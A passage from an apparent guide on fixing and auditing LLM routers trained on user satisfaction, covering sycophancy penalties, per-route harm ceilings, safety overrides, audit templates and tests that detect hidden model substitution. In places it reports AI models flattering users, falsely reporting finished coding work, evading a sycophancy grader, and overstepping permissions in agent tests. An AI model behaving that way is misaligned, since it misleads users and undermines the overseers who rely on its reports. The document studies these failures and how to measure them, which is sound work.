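The operator should also compare the router with the baseline twice, once on a random split of the queries and once with whole kinds of query held out. If the router is safer only on the random split, its advantage depends on future queries resembling past ones. In that case, the operator should repeat the test whenever a new kind of query appears.

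## Correct the feedback or constrain the router

When a route does worse than the single-model baseline, the operator can change the reward, limit which models may serve the route, override the router for certain topics, or remove a model from the pool. Trying them in roughly that order makes sense because each leaves the router less choice than the one before.

| Repair | What it costs | How its failure shows |
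|---|---|---|
| Change the reward | Tests, graders and a wait for later outcomes | The grader reports less sycophancy, but people checking the same answers do not |
| Set a harm ceiling for each route | Hundreds of test answers per model and route, and higher bills where cheap models fail | No model qualifies, or failures turn up among queries sorted into the wrong route |
| Override the router for a topic | Many needless switches, and complaints about them | Users reword messages to avoid the switch, or the substitute model does no better |
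| Remove a model | Everything the model did well | Its traffic moves to the next most sycophantic model |

### Change the reward

Where a test can show whether an answer was right, its result should replace the user's reaction. In the earlier coding example, the expensive model had 85 successes and the cheap one 80 when judged by users' reactions, but users had missed ten false reports of finished work from the expensive model. Tests would lower its count to 75 and leave the cheap model at 80. If the operator weighted reactions and tests equally, the models would tie at 80. If a verified reward still favours agreement, *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* treats that as a fault in the verifier, which the operator can look for and fix.

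Most requests for advice have no such test, so the operator has to wait for later outcomes, such as whether a programmer reopens a bug. If those outcomes take two weeks to arrive, a model that gets worse today keeps its traffic for at least that long. The operator should not count users who never come back as successes, because their outcomes are unknown.

The operator can also change who gives the feedback. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* conjectures that people who judge answers to their own prompts reward agreement more than independent raters do, because they may believe the mistake in the prompt. Nearly all router feedback comes from the person who wrote the query. The conjecture is untested, but the operator could check it by having other people judge a sample of the same answers.

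#### Work out the penalty

Where satisfaction has to stay in the reward, the operator can subtract a penalty for graded sycophancy:

score = predicted satisfaction − γ × sycophancy rate

The weight γ (gamma) sets how much satisfaction the operator will give up to avoid sycophancy. Here are the scores for the three models from the covariance example:

| Sycophancy | Satisfaction | Score, γ = 0.1 | Score, γ = 0.2 | Score, γ = 0.3 |
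|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| 0.20 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| 0.30 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.67 |

At a weight of 0.2 the models are equal, and any higher weight reverses their order. This break-even weight is the slope from the covariance rule, Cov(s, r) divided by the variance of s, so an operator can calculate it for any pool. It changes with prices, rising to 0.3 in the earlier example where the frankest model cost the most and λ was 0.01.

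*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* derives a similar penalty for training a single model. It asks for the smallest change to the trained model that stops training from increasing agreement with false claims. The answer is to subtract a fixed amount from the reward of every answer that agrees with a false claim:

penalty = max(0, (1/β) × log(m₁/m₀))

Here m₁ is the average of exp(β × reward) among agreeing answers, and m₀ is the same average among correcting ones. If m₀ is already higher than m₁, the penalty is zero. This result comes from a proof rather than an experiment, and the penalty only keeps sycophancy from rising. In the router example, a weight of 0.2 would likewise hold average sycophancy at its starting level of 20%, and lowering it would require a higher weight.

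If a router always picks the model with the top score, a small change in the penalty weight can redirect every query. At a weight of 0.19, the router sends everything to the most sycophantic model, and at 0.21 it sends everything to the frankest. Sycophancy drops from 30% to 10% and satisfaction from 76% to 72%, with no intermediate values. Real predictions vary from query to query, which makes the change more gradual, but the operator should still raise the weight in small steps.

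#### When the grader becomes the target

With a penalty in place, the router favours models that the grader scores well, including those whose flattery it misses. Suppose the third model flatters mostly by leaving out criticism, and the grader catches only half of it, so its measured sycophancy is 0.15. With γ at 0.3, the model scores 0.715, ahead of the other two at 0.69 and 0.68, and the router sends it all the traffic. The operator's chart then shows 15% sycophancy while users get 30%. Only a weight above 0.8 would put the frankest model ahead, and at that weight small grading errors would outweigh large differences in quality.

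Errors that affect every model alike do less damage. A grader that wrongly flags one acceptable answer in seven shrinks the measured gaps between models by a seventh, which raises the break-even weight from 0.2 to about 0.23.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* warns that any practical agreement detector will be noisy, partly because a neutral reply is hard to tell from a soft endorsement. It also warns that optimising against the detector risks exploiting its errors. The operator should therefore keep some human labels for each model out of the reward. If the rate measured by the grader falls but the rate in the human labels does not, the grader needs repair, and a higher γ would make things worse. Corrected refusal labels need the same check.

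### Set a ceiling for each route

With a penalty, a big enough lead in satisfaction can outweigh any rate of harm. A ceiling rules that out. A model may serve a route only if the upper confidence limit on its harm rate there is below a figure the operator has set in advance, and the router chooses among the models that qualify. Here is a ceiling of 2% applied to three models on medication questions:

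| Model | Failures in tests | Upper 95% limit | May serve the route |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 in 300 | 1.6% | Yes |
| B | 2 in 300 | 2.1% | No |
| C | 0 in 100 | 3.0% | No |

Model C passed all 100 tests, but that is too few to rule out a failure rate above 2%. A new model therefore has to pass tests before it gets real queries, whereas a bandit would try it on users to learn how often it fails.

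Five models and 20 routes make 100 limits, so the operator again has to divide the 5% error allowance among them. *C-SafeGen* (2026), a method for certifying that a text generator's risk stays under a limit, also divides its error allowance among the setups it tests. With equal shares, a model needs about 760 tests without a failure on each route to get its limit below 1%. Testing only two models per route leaves 40 limits and reduces the number of tests for each only to about 670.

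Repeated checks cause a similar problem. An operator who recalculates a limit every week, and admits a model the first time the limit falls below the ceiling, will admit unsafe models more often than the 5% suggests. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) derives bounds that hold simultaneously at all times. Its proof divides the record into blocks that double in length and gives them 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on of the error allowance, fractions that add up to 1. An operator can apply the same method by checking only after 300, 600 and 1,200 tests and splitting the 5% in the same proportions. With no failures, the limits are then 1.2%, 0.8% and 0.46%, compared with 1.0%, 0.5% and 0.25% if the operator had planned only a single check at that point.

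The operator also has to lower the ceiling to allow for grader error. *Safety Game* (2025) chooses among candidate answers under a cap on risk, and shows that the cap should be lowered by twice the largest possible error in a risk score. The error counts twice because the method measures each answer's risk relative to a fallback answer, whose score may also be wrong. For a plain harm rate, the operator subtracts the error once. If the measured rate could be half a percentage point too low, the 2% ceiling becomes 1.5%, and model A no longer qualifies.

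*Safety Game* also points out that the best choice under a cap is often at the cap itself, where a tiny change in scores can flip it. A cheap model near the ceiling could gain or lose a whole route with each batch of tests. Admitting models at 1.5% and removing them at 2% would prevent most of this switching.

The operator needs a plan for routes where no model qualifies, such as referring the user to a person. It also needs a similar ceiling on over-refusal.

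#### Chance-constrained routing

A ceiling relies on past tests. Anjarlekar and colleagues offer a guarantee about live answers, but it covers user satisfaction. Their router must satisfy the user on at least a set share of requests, for example 80% of 1,000, with at least 95% probability. A router that aimed for exactly 80% would fall short about half the time by chance, and even one that knew users' preferences perfectly would have to aim for about 82%. Theirs therefore adds a buffer to the target and updates its tally of the shortfall after every answer:

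new tally = max(0, old tally + step × (0.80 + buffer − Y))

Y is 1 if the user was satisfied and 0 if not. The router picks the model with the lowest value of cost minus tally × estimated satisfaction. In simulations, the router met the requirement in almost every trial, but it almost never did without either the tally or the buffer.

The guarantee sounds stronger than the evidence for it. Even the case study with five real models used simulated users, whose approval was calculated from a small judge model's scores. The proof also requires long runs. At 1,000 requests, its formula gives a buffer of 0.47, which would put the target at 127%. The target drops below 100% only after about 5,500 requests.

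Anjarlekar and colleagues compare their router with others in a table where the column for such guarantees is headed "Safety". An operator should not take the heading literally. In the three-model example, only the most sycophantic model satisfies users more than 75% of the time, so a 75% satisfaction guarantee would force most traffic to it. To guarantee safety, the design would have to change in several places:

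| Part of the router | Satisfaction version | Safety version |
|---|---|---|
| Success | The user approves | An independent grader finds no harm |
| Scope | All of a user's requests together | Each route separately |
| Little-tested model | Gets an optimistic estimate, so the router tries it | Gets a pessimistic estimate, so it waits for tests |
| After failures | Later successes make up the shortfall | Later successes do not cancel a harmful answer |
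| Fallback model | Known to satisfy users more often than the target | Known to stay below the harm ceiling on that route |

A target set over all requests together can be met even if one route always fails. A separate guarantee for each route would fix this, but a rare route gets too few queries to support one statistically. The satisfaction version also assumes feedback on every answer, while an operator can afford to have only a small share graded for harm. Finally, the proof assumes a fallback that is equally reliable on every request, and Anjarlekar and colleagues leave varying reliability to future work. A safety version would have to account for it, because harm rates vary a great deal between kinds of query.

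### Override the router for chosen topics

For some rare and serious conversations, an operator may not want the router to choose at all. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (September 2, 2025) describes such a plan. When ChatGPT detected signs of acute distress, it would send the conversation to a reasoning model, regardless of which model the user had selected. OpenAI had found in tests that reasoning models follow safety guidelines more consistently.

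*Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models* (lex-au, 2025) reports that on September 27, before OpenAI had disclosed the switching, users discovered that some messages were going to an undocumented model called gpt-5-chat-safety. The next day Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, acknowledged "strong reactions" in a statement quoted by Willison (2025). He said that OpenAI had started testing a safety router that switched models temporarily, one message at a time, and that ChatGPT would say which model was active if asked.

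The objections concerned both secrecy and scope. lex-au pointed out that OpenAI had announced a switch for acute distress, but Turley described one for "sensitive and emotional topics". The Decoder also noted this broader scope, and added that users would learn of a switch only if they asked.

Even a narrow trigger would have switched many people needlessly. OpenAI later estimated that about 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Suppose, using invented rates, that a detector catches 90% of these and wrongly flags one in 1,000 other messages. In a million messages, it would correctly flag 90 and wrongly flag about 1,000, so about eleven out of twelve switches would be mistakes. OpenAI also says that finding a useful share of such rare cases means tolerating false positives.

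On October 3, OpenAI began sending sensitive messages in ChatGPT to GPT-5 Instant, the fast default model, instead of the reasoning model. OpenAI had retrained Instant to respond better to distress, and according to its release notes, Instant now handled these conversations as well as the reasoning model did.

#### What the results measured

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 27, 2025) estimates that undesired responses in live traffic fell by 65% in conversations about severe mental health symptoms, by 65% in those about self-harm and suicide, and by about 80% in those showing emotional reliance on ChatGPT. Clinicians who compared the new model with GPT-4o on hard cases found 39% to 52% fewer undesired responses. They agreed with one another on 71% to 77% of judgments, so the exact percentages are imprecise, but disagreement alone is unlikely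 to explain a drop that large.

Most of this evidence is about the retrained model, not the switch. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the August and October versions of GPT-5 Instant. The share of acceptable answers rose from 27.3% to 92.6% on a mental health test and from 50.7% to 97.6% on an emotional reliance test. Language models graded the answers, and OpenAI had built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the August scores were low by design. OpenAI published no comparison of similar conversations with and without the switch, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the routing helped.

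#### What replaced the switch

The Decoder reported that when OpenAI removed the router for free and Go users in December 2025, it also stopped sending their distressed messages to models meant to handle them. OpenAI justified dropping this safety feature by saying that the new default, GPT-5.2 Instant, scored better on safety benchmarks.

So the default model now handles distress itself, instead of the router switching to another model. This is reasonable if the default handles distress as well as the model that used to take over, and since October that model had itself been the default. The change also ends the false alarms and the complaints about secret switching. ChatGPT can still override Plus and Pro users' choice of model for safety.

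Each new default model can undo the gain from relying on the default. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, the new model for Plus and Pro users, did significantly worse than its predecessor on a simulated self-harm test. OpenAI saw no increase in undesired responses when it tried the model with real users. It released the model and said it would investigate the mismatch. Free and Go users got a different model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and then GPT-6 Luna in October. An operator that drops an override in favour of a safer default should run the override's tests on each new default before release.

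### Remove a model from the pool

Removing a model is quick, needs no grader once the decision is made, and lowers the maximum sycophancy the router can reach. If the operator removes the most sycophantic of the three models, a router that always picks the highest-scoring model sends all its queries to the middle one, and sycophancy falls from 30% to 20%. Reaching 10% would require routing to the frankest model, which users still rate below the middle one.

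Removing a model also loses whatever it did well. A model that flatters people about their relationships may be the best one for database queries, and a ceiling would take only the relationship queries away from it. Removal makes more sense when a model fails on many routes, or when the operator can't sort queries reliably enough to keep it away from the dangerous ones.

No choice of models for the pool eliminates sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* found high rates of one form, giving in to a user's wrong answer, in all the base models it tested, before they had been trained on any human preferences. A router can at best match the least sycophantic model available for each query, so reducing sycophancy further requires retraining the models.

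### The paternalism objection

All four repairs give some people answers they would rate lower, and critics can fairly call this paternalistic. Adults may prefer a warm reply to a frank one, and they usually know more about their own lives than a grader does.

The objection is weaker against a penalty or a ceiling than against an override. People who use a router have already let the operator choose the model, and a router trained on user satisfaction also chooses for them, largely based on what other people liked. But if they select GPT-4o by name and another model answers, the operator has overridden their choice and should at least tell them without being asked.

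Defenders of the repairs reply that approval in the moment differs from what people endorse later. That is sometimes true, as with the marketing manager, who would rather have heard about her conversion rate before her boss did. But the three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues and the Claude.ai conversations suggest that many people do not change their minds. An operator that overrides these people can't claim to be doing what they will later want. It has to argue that the harm justifies overriding them anyway, which is paternalism, though perhaps defensible when someone is in danger. The objection to overriding users has little force when the harm falls on someone else, such as a relative in the user's care.

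An operator can test how often the reply holds by showing a random sample of users two answers to a question they asked a month ago, without saying which one they received, and asking which they would rather have had. If most still choose the agreeable answer on a low-stakes topic, the operator has little reason to penalise it there.

It can also ask people beforehand whether they want candour or warmth. In November 2025 OpenAI added "Candid" to the tones that ChatGPT users can choose. Chatbot Arena voters slightly preferred the less agreeable answer to a wrong claim when they had asked for criticism. A router could use a higher γ for people who choose candour and a lower one for people who choose warmth, but the ceiling on medication doses should be the same for both.

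## Prepare an independent audit

An operator that audits its own router has reasons to be lenient, because repairs cost money and can lower user satisfaction. An outside auditor lacks those reasons but depends on the operator for records. The one-page template below is filled in for an invented router with three models. Its last column shows how the auditor can check each record independently.

| Record | Entry | How the auditor checks it |
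|---|---|---|
| Router | Versions 12 to 14, September 1 to November 30, 2026 | Runs each stored version on logged queries and compares its choices with the log |
| Reward | Thumbs ratings and moving on, recorded within 24 hours, minus 0.01 per cent of cost | Reads the training code and recalculates the reward for 200 answers |
| Pool | Models A, B and C, each called by a dated version | Compares the version names with the providers' usage records |
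| Traffic by route | Logged for 99.6% of queries | Compares the number of logged answers with the number the providers billed |
| Choice probabilities | Logged for every choice; at least 1.67% for each model | Checks that models logged at 1.67% answered about that often |
| Comparison traffic | 5% of conversations; on relationship advice, A was sycophantic in 8% of answers and B in 18% | Regrades a random sample without seeing the models' names |
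| Changes | October 6: cost penalty doubled. November 9: new version of B | Looks for jumps in daily traffic that no entry explains |

The second half of the page gives a result for each route, using answers that the auditor sampled and graded.

| Route | Share of traffic, August → November | Failures found | Likely range | Ceiling | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheet help, model C | 40% → 41% | 12 sycophantic answers in 600 | 1.0–3.6% | 5% | Pass |
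| Relationship advice, model B | 4% → 9% | 108 sycophantic answers in 600 | 14.8–21.6% | 12% | Fail |
| Medication doses, model A | 0.3% → 0.3% | 0 harmful answers in 150 | 0–2.7% | 1% | Insufficient data |

A route passes if its whole range lies below the ceiling, fails if the whole range lies above it, and otherwise has insufficient data. The three results share a 5% error allowance, so to pass, the medication route would need 408 answers without a failure. Until then, the operator should treat the route as untested, even though the auditor found nothing wrong.

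Model A, the single-model baseline here, gave 48 sycophantic answers to the same 600 relationship questions. That is low enough to pass, so the operator can send those questions to A while repairing the reward. The auditor should fill in the second table again for over-refusals, and should also comment on the ceilings, because a pass means little if the operator set the ceiling at a level that any model would meet.

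### When to audit again

Four events should trigger a new audit: a new model or model version, a changed reward, a retrained router, and a large shift in traffic. Most of these need only a partial audit. After a change to the reward, for example, the auditor can run the old and new routers on the same stored queries and regrade only the routes where their choices differ.

The operator can use the last audit to work out what counts as a large shift. The upper limit for spreadsheet help was 3.6%, which is 1.4 points below the ceiling. If model B's sycophancy rate on these queries is 10 percentage points higher than model C's, moving 14% of the queries from C to B would use up that margin (0.14 × 10 = 1.4). A shift of that size should therefore trigger an audit of the route, even if nobody changed anything on purpose.

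A router that learns from every answer is always being retrained, so the retraining trigger would fire constantly. Its operator should rely on the traffic trigger and a fixed schedule, such as once a quarter.

Changes outside the router can matter just as much. Some Claude models pass flagged requests to a less capable model, and *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, points out that Anthropic can retune the filters that flag these requests at any time. A result for the combined system can become outdated even without a new model. The record of changes should therefore also include new filters, memory features and standing instructions.

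### What outsiders can test without logs

Researchers without access to logs can send a fixed set of questions to a service and record which model answers. *Safety-Filter Fallback on Consumer-Health Questions in a Large Language Model* (Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test of Claude Fable 5, whose filter sent flagged requests to Claude Opus 4.8. The researchers entered 500 common health questions once each over four days in June 2026, and the filter sent 243 (48.6%) to Opus. The share was 88.9% for cancer questions and zero for questions about treatment. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 218 of the 243 diverted questions, which suggests that most were harmless.

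The 48.6% figure may not hold for health questions in general. Adiniaev and colleagues used the first 500 questions, in alphabetical order, from a benchmark, which probably favours questions beginning with "Can", such as whether people can survive a disease. "Survive" was also among the words most likely to trigger a switch.

They tested a safety filter, but the same method works on a router trained on feedback. The auditor should send each question several times on different days, because some routers choose a model based on more than the question. According to GitHub's *About Copilot auto model selection*, Copilot's choice also depends on which models are available and running well at that moment.

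#### Identifying a hidden model

If a service doesn't name the model, an auditor can try to identify it from its text. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, do this by asking for random numbers. Language models are bad at being random, and each has its own habits. The researchers train a classifier on answers from known models, then count how many of a service's answers look unusual for the model it advertises. They estimate the share of queries that went to a substitute as:

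diverted share = (f − a) / (q − a)

Here f is the share of the service's answers that are unusual, a is the share when the advertised model answers, and q is the share when the substitute answers. If a is 2%, q is 82% and f is 26%, the service diverted 30% of the queries to the substitute.

In tests on 17 commercial and open models, 80 queries detected a 30% diversion 85% of the time on average, with false alarms in 1.7% of honest cases. That detection rate covers 218 of the 272 pairs of models. The other 54 pairs were too hard to tell apart, often because the models were closely related. *KBF* (2026) instead uses questions at the edge of a model's knowledge. It detected all 155 test substitutions and raised no false alarms in 16 honest cases.

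These methods are designed to catch resellers that advertise one model and serve a cheaper one, and they work poorly on routers. A router chooses a model based on the question, so asking for random numbers identifies only the model that handles such requests, not the one that handles questions about relationships. If a router picks between a quick model and a reasoning model from the same family, the two may also be too similar for these methods to tell apart.

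*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that a dishonest provider could also cheat by recognising specially built test queries and sending them to the advertised model. Ordinary questions, like those from Adiniaev and colleagues, are harder to recognise as a test. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) considers providers that substitute models at random or limit the information they return.

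Probes can't reveal the reward, the traffic on each route or how users reacted. If a router starts sending relationship questions to another model in November, an outsider can date the change but can't tell whether the router learned to do this from feedback, an employee changed λ, or the usual model was down. Test accounts also lack the history and stored memories of real users, which may affect the choice of model and the answer.

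### What system cards test

A system card is a developer's public report on a model's abilities and safety tests. In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI describes a single system made up of models and a router, but focuses on two of the models, gpt-5-main and gpt-5-thinking. Results for individual models don't show how often ChatGPT as a whole fails.

The later GPT-5.1 had an Auto mode that chose between its Instant and Thinking models. Willison complained that its card gave hardly any detail about what the safety benchmark tested, beyond category names such as "mental health".

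The card for GPT-5.4 Thinking comes closer to measuring a route. OpenAI estimated that 99.9534% of the model's outputs would comply with its harassment policy, without counting the other safeguards around the model. It based the estimate on the kinds of conversation GPT-5.2 Thinking had received, so the figure reflects real use. But the estimate holds only while the new model receives similar conversations, and a change in routing could change which conversations it receives.

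OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) likewise reports its main safety tests on the model without system-level safeguards. But an appendix shows that OpenAI can test a whole product. OpenAI tested dots, always-on agents that run on Astra, with the software and confirmation rules that surround the model. In one test, a dot completed a series of tasks with changing permissions. When the number of tasks between the first and the last rose from five to ten, the share of runs flagged for moderate overstepping rose from 8.6% to 19.7%. Tests of single tasks would probably have missed this increase.

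A similar test for a router would send difficult prompts through the finished product, then report which models answered and how often the system failed. Vals AI, an independent testing company, came close to this with Claude Fable 5. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, it published one set of scores that included Opus's answers to diverted questions and another that counted every refusal as a failure. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the score was 93.18% with Opus's answers and 55.56% without them. The first score is closer to what people get if they allow the switch to Opus, and the gap shows how much that score depends on Opus.

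### Telling users which model answered

Copilot users can see which model wrote each response by hovering over it, and GitHub also displays the name in its command-line tool and at the end of its cloud agent's responses. Users can choose a specific model instead of the router. People on individual plans may receive models that are still under evaluation, unless they opt out. In *Auto model selection now routes based on your task in VS Code*, GitHub promised "no quality regression" based on its own evaluations but gave no figures that an outsider could check.

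Anthropic is more open about its safety switches than OpenAI was in September 2025, when ChatGPT named the active model only if asked. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* says Claude displays a notice and labels the response with the model that wrote it. If users turn off automatic switching, the conversation pauses instead of switching models. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* says that when developers set up a fallback, the response includes the name of the model that answered.

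Some ChatGPT users have reported being switched to another model without clear notice. In the forum thread *Behavior regression in GPT-4o narrative and psychological depth (Oct 2025)*, one user wrote that the desktop site showed the other model only behind a small icon and that the mobile app didn't show it at all. In *GPT-5.5 thinking silently routed to 5.4 for 8 days*, LyraHalewick reported selecting GPT-5.5 Thinking, but an export of the account's data listed GPT-5.4 Thinking for every message.

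These are users' reports, and the second may describe a faulty label rather than a real switch. Another user in that thread saw the same message labelled 5.5 on a phone and 5.4 in a browser. When asked, the model always gave the name the user had selected. The labels later returned to normal, and nobody in the thread found the cause. If a product's labels disagree, an auditor needs the server's log to find out which model ran.

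Showing the model's name can also affect the feedback, which is why Cursor hides it from team members by default. An operator could get most of both benefits by showing the name after the user has rated the answer or moved on.

### Which rules reach a router

On September 29, 2026, the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI). According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the accord calls for companies "training and deploying frontier models" to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, and to have an internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee check that the controls work. It creates no new legal requirements.

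In December, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31. But the pledges remain voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

The accord doesn't make clear whether those auditors must examine routers. Its controls cover alignment during deployment, which could include how a company distributes queries among its models. But the risks it names are cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models breaking into computer systems, so an auditor could check all of these without measuring sycophancy on any route.

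It is also unclear whether the accord's terms cover a company that routes between other firms' models, because "training and deploying" could mean companies that do both or companies that do either. The accord binds only its six signatories, which include neither Arena nor GitHub's owner, Microsoft. Auditors may therefore examine the models that OpenAI and Anthropic supply to such services, but the accord requires nobody to examine how the services choose between models.

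The word "model" is also ambiguous. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) argues that OpenAI's presentation of GPT-5 deliberately blurs its meaning, because routing, safety mechanisms and reasoning options all became part of what the public regards as the model. Retraining the router changes what a rule regulates if the rule covers the whole system, but if it covers only the component models, a company could retrain the router every week without triggering any new duty.

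An operator should check the same points in California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI, and in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It needs to know whether "model" includes a service assembled from several models, and whether the duties apply to a company that offers models it did not train. If the wording doesn't settle this, the operator should ask the regulator before assuming that its suppliers' compliance covers the router.

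Customers can demand an audit even if the rules don't require one. A hospital that buys a routed assistant could write the template and the four triggers into its contract, choose the auditor itself, and require the operator to suspend any medical route that fails or has insufficient data.
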